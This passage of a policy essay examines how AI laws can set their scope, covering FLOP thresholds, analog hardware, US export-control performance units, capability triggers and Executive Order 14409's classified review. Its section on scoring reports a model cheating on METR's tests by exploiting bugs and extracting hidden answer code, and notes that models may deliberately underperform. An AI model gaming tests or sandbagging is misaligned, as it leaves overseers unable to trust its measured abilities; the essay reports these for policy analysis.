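The proposal leaves "operation" undefined for the analog array. The word could mean a conversion at the edge of the grid, one complete weighted sum, or each multiplication and addition that a digital chip would have needed. For the grid of 1,000 rows and columns, the count ranges from 1,000 to almost two million, depending on the definition. A developer's lawyer would argue for the lowest count, and with penalties at stake a court might accept it. Heim and Koessler were concerned with different types of arithmetic, so it is understandable that their footnote leaves out machines that do no arithmetic in steps. Still, a legislature would not solve the hardware problem by adopting their wording.

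Lawmakers can agree on a factor for converting an analog chip's work into FLOP, or they can read the law literally and count that work as zero. Japan does both with its car tax, which for most cars is based on engine displacement, the volume the pistons sweep. A rotary engine has no ordinary pistons, so officials multiply its chamber volume by 1.5 and tax the result as displacement. An electric car has no displacement, so it is taxed at the lowest rate however powerful it is.

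### How US export controls changed their unit

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has used both options. To decide which computers and chips need an export licence, it measures their speed instead of the total computation in a training run. But it has still had to compare machines that compute in different ways, and it has replaced its unit of measurement more than once.

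For over a decade the unit was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which replaced it, sets out the old calculation. An exporter first adjusted the speed of each computing element for the length of its numbers:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

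R is the element's calculating rate and WL the word length in bits. At 64 bits the bracket equals 1, and at 16 bits it equals one half. The exporter then combined the elements, from the fastest to the slowest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The coefficients accounted for processors working together imperfectly. When processors shared memory, each one after the first counted for 75% of its speed, so four processors rated at 1,000 each had a combined rating of 3,250. When processors were linked by data channels, the coefficients also depended on the speed of the links and the number of processors.

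By 2004 this formula ranked computers badly. Makers of ordinary processors had added instructions for short numbers, to handle sound and video, and CTP counted these. According to the bureau, this overstated the scientific ability of cheap machines by up to a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the ability of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which mattered more for national security. Officials considered counting processors instead, or adding the speed of memory and connections to the formula, but found that every alternative suggested since 1999 was either hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

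They settled on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is the peak rate of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The main control level was 0.75, which a computer exceeded above about 0.83 trillion operations per second with vector processors, or 2.5 trillion without them. The weights were based on comparisons of how the two types of processor performed on real applications and a standard benchmark, and the bureau called 0.3 "a rough approximation".

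The bureau converted some of its lower thresholds to the new unit by finding a chip that performed at the old level, calculating its APP and rounding up. For a level of 6 million theoretical operations per second, for example, it used Intel's 386 processor. An AI regulator could do something similar by training the same model on a GPU cluster and on a new kind of machine, then expressing the old threshold in a unit that suits the new machine. The result would depend on the model chosen, and training a model large enough for a fair test would be expensive.

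APP was a poor measure for AI chips. A processor that could not handle 64-bit floating-point numbers scored zero, however fast it was at the short-number arithmetic that AI developers wanted. So when the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China, its rule (Federal Register, 2022) counted short-number operations again. The rule multiplied trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, with 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 4,992. To be restricted, a chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

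The 2022 rule is unusual because it defined an operation for machines without digital arithmetic. It covered analog multipliers, photonic units, spiking units and memristors (components whose resistance can store a weight). Each time such a unit updated an output based on N inputs, the update counted as 2N − 1 operations. For analog units, exporters then multiplied trillions of operations per second by 8, as though every analog value were an 8-bit number. An analog chip would therefore reach the limit of 4,800 at 600 trillion operations per second.

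This shows that a regulator can write a definition, but that much of it has to be convention. The rule counted every adjustable weight as an input. Read literally, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs with 1,000 weights has N = 2,000 and takes 3,999 operations, twice the usual figure for a GPU. The factor of 8 is also a convention, because an analog cell's precision depends on how noisy it is. An analog output changes continuously, so someone still has to decide when it has been "updated". For a spiking unit, the count could be many times higher or lower depending on whether an update means a time step or a pulse.

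The definition lasted about a year. One company or trade group (the bureau does not name its commenters) complained that only a few specialists could fully understand the 2022 rules. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials rejected that description but simplified the calculation anyway, and removed the paragraph on analog units along with the rest of the old test. The new unit was Total Processing Performance (TPP):

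TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, and the 2 follows the industry convention of counting each step as two operations. The main limit stayed at 4,800, with a lower limit of 1,600 for chips with enough performance per square millimetre. The bureau dropped the test of connection speed, which Nvidia had met by selling China the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links. Export Compliance Daily reported that the bureau wanted to cover chips that had fallen below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training.

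The same report describes the new limits as applying to chips with at least one "digital processing unit". Read literally, this would no longer cover a purely analog chip. Nearly every analog AI chip also contains digital circuits, but a formula based on those circuits alone could miss most of the chip's computation. The bureau made the rule simpler but may have left a gap, which is reasonable as long as the chips in that gap cannot train large models.

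The table shows how much one operation adds under each measure, relative to an operation on 64-bit numbers. It leaves out the weights for vector processors and the coefficients for combining several processors.

| Length of the numbers | Count in the AI laws | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
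| 4 bits | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Officials stopped counting operations on short numbers in 2006 because including them overstated a computer's value for scientific work. They began counting them again in 2022 because AI depends on them. Both the hardware and the government's concern had changed. For an AI law, the right weight for an 8-bit or analog operation would likewise depend on how much it adds to a model's abilities, which no one can determine from the chip alone.

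The bureau also had two advantages that AI regulators lack. It could use the highest speed a manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, but such documents don't give the total number of operations in a training run. It could also change the unit by issuing a rule, although in 2006 the President first had to send Congress a report justifying the new level. The American states have put their unit in the statute, so changing it requires a new law. The European Commission may amend the AI Act's thresholds and add "benchmarks and indicators", but it is less clear whether that power lets it replace floating-point operations with another unit.

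### Neutral in wording, neutral in coverage

Legislators already have a principle for such cases, called technology neutrality. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce held that rules should "neither require nor assume a particular technology". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is also worded broadly, on the grounds that protection tied to particular techniques would be easy to circumvent. The principle is attractive for AI, but it combines two aims that can conflict.

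A trigger is neutral in wording if a regulator can apply it to any machine without redefining its unit. A threshold in dollars is neutral because every machine costs money, and a threshold in kilowatt-hours of electricity is neutral too. A threshold in floating-point operations stops being neutral once training moves to analog arrays. A threshold in "operations" is a little more neutral, since it covers every kind of digital arithmetic.

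A trigger is neutral in coverage if it covers the same models regardless of the hardware used to train them. Suppose two developers train equally capable models, one on GPUs and the other on an analog machine that uses a tenth of the electricity. A threshold in kilowatt-hours applies to both machines without rewording, but it might cover the first model and miss the second. A count of equivalent operations would treat the two models alike if they had the same design and training data, but someone would first have to write rules for converting analog work into digital steps.

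A law sometimes has to name technologies in order to treat them alike. The 2006 export formula gave vector processors three times the weight of others so that machines with similar practical performance would get similar scores. The factor of 8 for analog units in 2022 was also a conversion between types of machine. Such factors need revision as the machines improve, so someone has to keep measuring the machines' performance.

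Broad wording also makes the law less clear. A developer using GPUs knows fairly well what "integer or floating-point operations" means. If the law referred to "computation by any physical process", it would cover analog chips, but no developer, even among the many who use ordinary hardware, could work out its total without further guidance. A lawmaker could keep the precise phrase for digital chips and add a separate rule for other hardware, as the 2022 export controls did. The uncertainty would then affect only the few companies that use other hardware.

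## How can a law define its scope by what a model can do?

A tester applies a capability-based trigger by giving the model tasks and grading its answers, without needing to know whether the developer trained it on GPUs, analog arrays or spiking chips. The trigger is neutral in wording because it does not refer to a particular kind of machine. It is also neutral in coverage because two equally capable models get the same result, even if training one of them involved no countable operations. The trigger can also cover a capable distilled model that a FLOP count would miss.

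*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, uses a definition that covers models at the frontier of capability and the agents and robots built on them, with no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. This definition would suit any hardware, but a developer could hardly tell from it whether a law applied.

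Hardware can still affect the result through the conditions of the test. Many models do better when they use more computation on each answer, so a model will get more done on faster chips if the tester allows an hour per task, or on cheaper chips if the tester allows ten dollars. Arguably the higher score is the right one, since people who use those chips can get more out of the model. Limiting the number of operations instead would bring back the problem of how to count them. An analog model might also work properly only on the chip it was trained on, because the cells on each chip differ slightly. The tester would then need access to the developer's machine.

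A legislature can write a capability-based trigger in four ways. It can set a level of ability, compare a model with the best models available, compare it with models above a compute threshold, or let an authority decide which models qualify. Each depends on tests, which are much less reliable than calculations of training compute.

### A fixed level of ability

A law could, for example, cover any model that solves at least 60% of a published set of hacking problems. The developer could test a finished model to find out whether the law covers it, but could only forecast the result before training. Such a rule is still about as clear as a capability-based trigger can be, provided the law also specifies which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets.

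A law with a fixed capability threshold would cover more models each year as models improve, much as falling chip prices bring more developers over a FLOP threshold. Lawmakers may want this for a dangerous ability, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous when fifty other models can do the same. But a fixed threshold on a general test of knowledge or reasoning would soon cover ordinary products, and the legislature would have to keep raising it.

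Lawmakers can also name an ability without setting a score. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, lists types of "reportable activity". Some are events, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model's attempt to evade human control. Others are abilities. One is "capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure. Another is the ability to help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise obtain. A third is evidence that a model can, without being prompted, materially speed up or automate AI research, where this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

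In Kaplow's terms, this list is a set of standards. Suppose a model halves the time an experienced hacker needs to break into a hospital's network. One lawyer could call that a material acceleration, and another could reply that the hacker would have got in anyway. Developers can tell that a model that writes poor code falls outside the wording and that one that finds new vulnerabilities every day falls inside it. For models in between, they would need an agency's guidance or a court's decision. Naming the ability does at least keep the law focused on the harm, and the wording can outlast any particular test.

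The bill leaves its scope to the Secretary of Commerce, who would designate the models and developers it covers, giving the list "particular weight". Only those developers would then have to report. A company that found one of these abilities in an undesignated model would have no duty to tell anyone.

### A position relative to the best models

A law can avoid setting a fixed capability level by comparing each model with its competitors. Two recent definitions do this with a one-year margin, although neither was written as a statute. One comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the Forum's definition and uses its own version to decide which companies should undergo independent audits of their safety practices.

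| | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the definition covers | general-purpose models | general-purpose models and systems |
| Performance required | better than all other models widely deployed for at least 12 months | no more than a year behind the state of the art |
| Evidence | a range of conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities | a broad suite of general capability benchmarks |

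Brundage and colleagues think the main difference is that their definition includes systems. A system is a model plus the software around it, such as a program that lets the model search the web or run code. Under their definition, a developer could bring an older model back into scope by giving it better tools.

Which models a definition covers also depends on the evidence it accepts. A general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skills and mediocre results elsewhere could qualify under the Forum's definition, which accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities, but it would fall outside the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that regulators could add separate thresholds for particular dangers.

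Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how the set of covered models changes over time. When Meta released it in July 2024, the company reported a score of 51.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best model that had been on the market for a year was the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and even an improved version of GPT-4 scored 41.4% in Meta's comparison. On this one test, both definitions would have covered Llama. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which scored 53.6%, in May 2024. Once GPT-4o had been available for a year, in mid-May 2025, Llama would have dropped out of both definitions, less than ten months after its release. GPT-4o would have dropped out in June 2025, a year after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 59.4%.

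Llama had not become any safer, since anyone could still download its parameters and it could do everything it had done in July 2024. Its training compute was still above the European threshold. A defender of the relative approach could argue that by 2025 the public had a year's experience with models of this quality, so their risks were better understood. That is a fair reason to stop studying a model closely, but a weaker reason to lift a duty to report incidents or protect parameters from theft, because a criminal can keep using an old model as long as it works.

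The choice of test could also have changed the date. In Meta's comparison, Llama scored 88.6% at following detailed instructions and GPT-4o scored 85.6%. Both definitions call for a range of tests, but neither includes a rule for combining the results when a model leads on some and trails on others. A statute would have to name the tests and weight them, and the list would have to be kept up to date.

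Lawyers would also dispute what "widely deployed" means. Anthropic released Mythos, a model notable for its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to about 50 organizations in April 2026 and expanded access to about 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). If 200 organizations do not amount to wide deployment, the Forum's 12 months have not begun, and weaker models can stay in scope for longer. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* refers to the state of the art, which Mythos might have advanced as soon as Anthropic finished it. That definition can be hard to apply because a developer cannot easily compare its own model with a rival's unreleased one.

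How many systems the law covers would depend on how fast AI progresses. If progress slowed, competitors would continue to catch up, and Brundage and colleagues' definition would cover every system that equalled the best level from a year earlier. The covered group could therefore grow, although they expect a slowdown to leave very few systems in scope because the year-old level would be close to today's best. Under the Forum's definition, a model must exceed the old level. If two models had been tied for first place for over a year, neither would outperform the other, and the law might cover no models.

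The year's delay makes the law a good deal clearer. If a developer plans to release a model within the next 12 months, every model in the Forum's comparison is already on sale, so the developer can look up the scores it would have to beat. (The EU's standard of "high-impact capabilities" has no such delay.) But the developer doesn't yet know its own model's score. A company trying to build the best model in the world can assume that the law will apply, but one building a mid-sized model may not know until training is over, and a good result could bring legal duties it hadn't planned for.

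Like Heim and Koessler, Brundage and colleagues accept that cruder measures such as compute are often easier to administer. They want lawmakers who adopt a capability threshold like theirs to make it easy to change.

### Equivalence to models above a compute threshold

Legislators can also keep a compute threshold and extend the law to any model that performs as well as those above it. An early 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It also covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform similarly to a model trained with that much computation in 2024, as measured by the benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

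An equivalence clause would work for models trained on unfamiliar hardware. Only the reference model, trained on ordinary digital chips, needs an operation count. A model trained on an analog machine has no such count, but a tester can compare its scores with the reference model's. Lawmakers therefore would not have to decide how to convert analog computation into a number of operations.

The reference model is hard to identify. In early 2024, no developer had publicly confirmed training a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company would have had to compare its planned model with one that might not have existed. Even when such models exist, those trained with the same amount of computation differ in quality because some developers have better data and algorithms. A new model might match the weakest model above the threshold but fall well short of the strongest.

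Fixing the reference in 2024 also meant that the clause would cover less expensive models every year. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, a developer in 2027 could match a 2024 model with a sixteenth of the operations, or about 6 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million in chip costs for the original, so the new model would cost a little over $4 million, or less if chips also became cheaper, which startups and some universities can afford.

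Startups and open-source developers complained about this kind of uncertainty, and by the summer of 2024 the clause was gone. The amended bill covered only models that met both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold, so a developer with a small budget could not come under the law by accident. Without the clause, however, the bill could no longer cover an efficient model below 10^26 operations. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, some of which the deleted clause would have covered.

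An equivalence clause is clear for developers above the compute threshold and for those far below it that use ordinary methods. It is least clear for the developers it exists to cover, those with an unusually efficient algorithm or a new kind of machine, because they have little experience on which to base a reasonable expectation.

### Designation by an authority: Executive Order 14409

The remaining option is to let an official decide which models the rules cover. President Trump chose this option in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government computers against hackers. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)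 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for working with developers.

Officials use a classified testing process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the CISA director and the president's science adviser. Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

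Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. Mondaq reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days. Taking part is voluntary, and by its own terms the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

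The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not further define "covered frontier model." The service, which advises Congress, also warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to participate, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

A White House official announced in early August that the framework was complete. The Next Web reported that the cyber benchmarks and the threshold were classified, and that the White House would not publish the framework even though it was unclassified. The administration presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at a meeting on 4 August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*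 (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that the framework reportedly covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A source familiar with the meeting told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. If these reports are right, officials have combined a relative test with a named danger and left both vague. The framework also seems to leave out models whose parameters anyone can download, including those from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A trigger that doesn't depend on training hardware can still miss capable models because of how their developers release them.

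### Should the threshold be secret?

Security is a serious reason to keep the benchmark secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the arrangement but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that attackers could use detailed tests of offensive hacking to evaluate and improve their own systems. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test questions.

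The drawback is that a developer cannot tell from any public document whether its model is covered. Hickok notes that staff without security clearance might not be allowed to see the test results, so some developers may not find out even after the test. Campus Technology observes that customers, researchers and smaller developers cannot judge whether officials apply the rules consistently. The large companies at the August meeting know more than everyone else. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

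Because the framework is voluntary, no company can be fined for misjudging a threshold it cannot see, and the constitutional objection to vague laws has much less force. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. They advise developers to test their own models' cyber capabilities and to consider which employees need security clearances. The government also has stronger tools. This summer it used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

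De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the review will apply. She proposes following export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI models, officials would publish a simple test and the categories of capability that lead to designation, but keep the detailed hacking benchmarks classified.

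This would be a clear improvement, though export controls are only partly comparable. A manufacturer can read the length of a key or the speed of a chip from its own specifications, but a model has no hacking score until someone runs the test. Publishing the pass mark is also of little use if the test is secret, so the public test would have to be a separate, rougher one. Some models would pass it but fall below the classified threshold, and their developers would face an unnecessary inquiry. A model that failed the public test but exceeded the classified threshold would be a more serious problem, because its developer would think the model was not covered.

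The order partly makes up for the missing definition by letting a developer ask in advance whether its model is covered. Tax authorities do something similar when they rule on a transaction before a company completes it. But the answer is less useful if it comes late, and Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. By that stage the developer has already paid for the training and can use the answer only to plan the release date.

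A separate objection is about who decides. The law firm briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final determination, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Outside assessors would make the decisions easier to verify without exposing the tests, but they would not give developers earlier notice.

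### An agency that publishes its thresholds

An authority can also choose publicly which models to cover. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue regulations with "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have to consult developers, academics and security experts, among others, and minimize ambiguity as far as practicable. The designations would be binding. A designated developer would have seven days to report a listed incident or ability, and could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues.

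Nobody can tell from the bill which models it would cover, but Commerce's regulations could be as precise as any statute. Commerce could also replace an outdated test faster than Congress could amend a law. In exchange, Congress would give up control over the scope. The principle the bill sets, significant risk to national security or public safety, is broad, though US courts have accepted very broad principles before.

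The bill would also cover a company that fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a covered model, if the Secretary determines that the change takes the model over a threshold. A small company that adapts someone else's model would then have to follow the regulations, even if it had never trained a model on the scale of a frontier developer's.

How well the bill would work with new hardware depends on how Commerce applies the words "or other". Commerce could satisfy them with a set of hacking and biology tests, which would work for a model trained on any hardware. It could also choose a threshold of 10^26 operations, but then an agency would have to decide how many operations an analog chip's work counts as.

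## Can capability be measured well enough to carry a legal duty?

To apply a capability-based trigger, someone has to choose a test, get the model to do its best on it, score the answers, and compare the score with the threshold. An error at any step can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. In cases testers published in 2026, one decision about method raised a model's score from 63% to nearly 100%, and another made a different model's score more than twenty times as large. Neither decision depended on the chips used in training, so a model trained on analog hardware would be just as hard to measure.

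### Choosing the test

A legal test has to measure the ability that worries lawmakers, be hard enough to tell current models apart, and give different testers the same result. Few tests do all of this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies similar criteria to tests of hacking ability. It rejects Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because models already score about 93%. CyberGym, in which a model has to trigger known flaws in real software, looks more promising, with a best score of about 20% on its full set of 1,507 tasks. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of those tasks, using the company's own test software. The two scores come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a statute that named CyberGym without specifying the tasks and test software would let developers choose both.

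Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) also tend to saturate, which means that the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that this usually takes one to three years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Officials can still use a saturated test to check whether a model passes a fixed threshold of, say, 60%, but they can't use it to rank the best models, as a relative definition requires.

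The test questions may be faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set, so a perfect programmer might have scored only 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

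A sound test may still be weak evidence about harm. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the hacking thresholds AI companies have set for themselves and found that many rely solely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about real attacks. They propose combining test results with information about attackers and defenses in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on one another. This could produce a better estimate of risk, but a developer could hardly predict the result from reading the law.

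### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out what a model can do. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

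| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law covered models that scored 80% or more, GPT-6 Astra would be covered with one harness and exempt with the other. Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness, but more reasoning didn't always help, since the model scored higher with none than with a little. The best result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

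ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The second figure seems more relevant to a law about danger, since the public can use those tools too. But officials would then depend on software that the developer designs and can change.

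It is easy to lose track of test conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that the official harness contributed a lot to GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores because it did not retain the model's reasoning or condense its history. OpenAI is defending its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this claim.

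A score is a lower limit on what a model can do, because somebody may later find a better harness. If a law based the duty on the best performance anyone could achieve, a developer could never be sure its model was exempt. Fixing the harness in law would remove that uncertainty, but some capable models would go unregulated until officials updated the test. Fixing the harness and reviewing it every year is probably the more workable choice.

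A developer may also deliberately lower a model's score, or the model may deliberately underperform. For both reasons, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has the ability.

### Scoring the answers

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to score a model that cheats. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the problem. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

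| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as a failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as a success | more than 270 hours | none given |

If a law covered any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours (a normal working week), GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the usual method and covered under the other two. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

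A legislature could pick one method, but each has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the law is concerned with whether a model can do honest programming work, but if the concern is hacking, a model that breaks into its own test has arguably demonstrated that ability. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR also believes that the prompts and wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so two testers who scored cheating the same way could still get different results.

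METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. That is a sensible way for experts to work, but in a law it would be a standard, and a developer could not have calculated the answer beforehand.

Chance also matters when a test has few runs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on a simulated company network called TLO, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs in one AISI evaluation and six of ten in a later one. The exact 95% confidence intervals, 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. But if the legal threshold were a 50% success rate, the model would have been exempt after the first evaluation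 and covered after the second.

### Comparing the score with the threshold

Since single benchmarks saturate and measure only some abilities, a lawmaker might prefer an average of many. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks and fits a curve to the results on each one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Because the calculation estimates capability and difficulty from the same results, an unchanged model's value can change when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks.

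A threshold of 142.5 shows what this could mean in law. The table gives three models' values, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets, from two Epoch AI editions. The first covers models up to December 2025, and the later one runs into August 2026.

| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, September 2025 (Google) | 142.1 (136.3 to 144.5) | 143.4 (139.7 to 146.5) |
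| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 140.5 (136.0 to 142.2) | 143.0 (140.0 to 144.5) |

All three models would have been exempt under the earlier edition and covered under the later one. o1's score changed by 0.4 points. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so that is roughly ten days of progress, too little to be a meaningful difference in danger. Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed by 2.5 points, or about two months of progress. Such cases are not rare, because the confidence intervals of more than two dozen models in the later edition include 142.5.

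A law could deal with some of this by stating how to treat uncertainty. A rule that favored developers would cover a model only when its whole interval was above 142.5, which would exempt all three models under both editions. A more cautious rule would cover a model whenever any part of its interval was above 142.5. o1 and Gemini would then be covered under both editions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 would still be covered under one and exempt under the other. Lawmakers could also name one edition and have testers place new models on its fixed curves, which would keep old results stable until the benchmarks in that edition saturated.

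Naming the index is not enough either, because Anthropic publishes its own version with a different selection of benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's warning that its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. They read values of about 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 152 for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's chart, while Epoch AI's values are 150.0 and 155.0. The gap is about five points for the first model and three for the second, so adding a constant would not convert one version to the other. A threshold of 153 would cover Opus 4.6 under Epoch AI's version but not under Anthropic's.

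### When to test

A test of the finished model comes too late if the law requires a developer to protect the model's parameters during training, or to warn a regulator before training begins. It may even come too late for a duty that starts at release, since the developer could have been using the model internally for months.

A regulator could use forecasts to let one evaluation cover the next few models. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it relied on its earlier judgement about GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain severe risks. It then checked that the new model was an incremental improvement. METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend. But METR's conclusion depended on there being no risky changes to the model's architecture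 or training incentives. A developer that moved to a new kind of machine would probably change the architecture as well, and it would have no earlier models of the same type from which to forecast.

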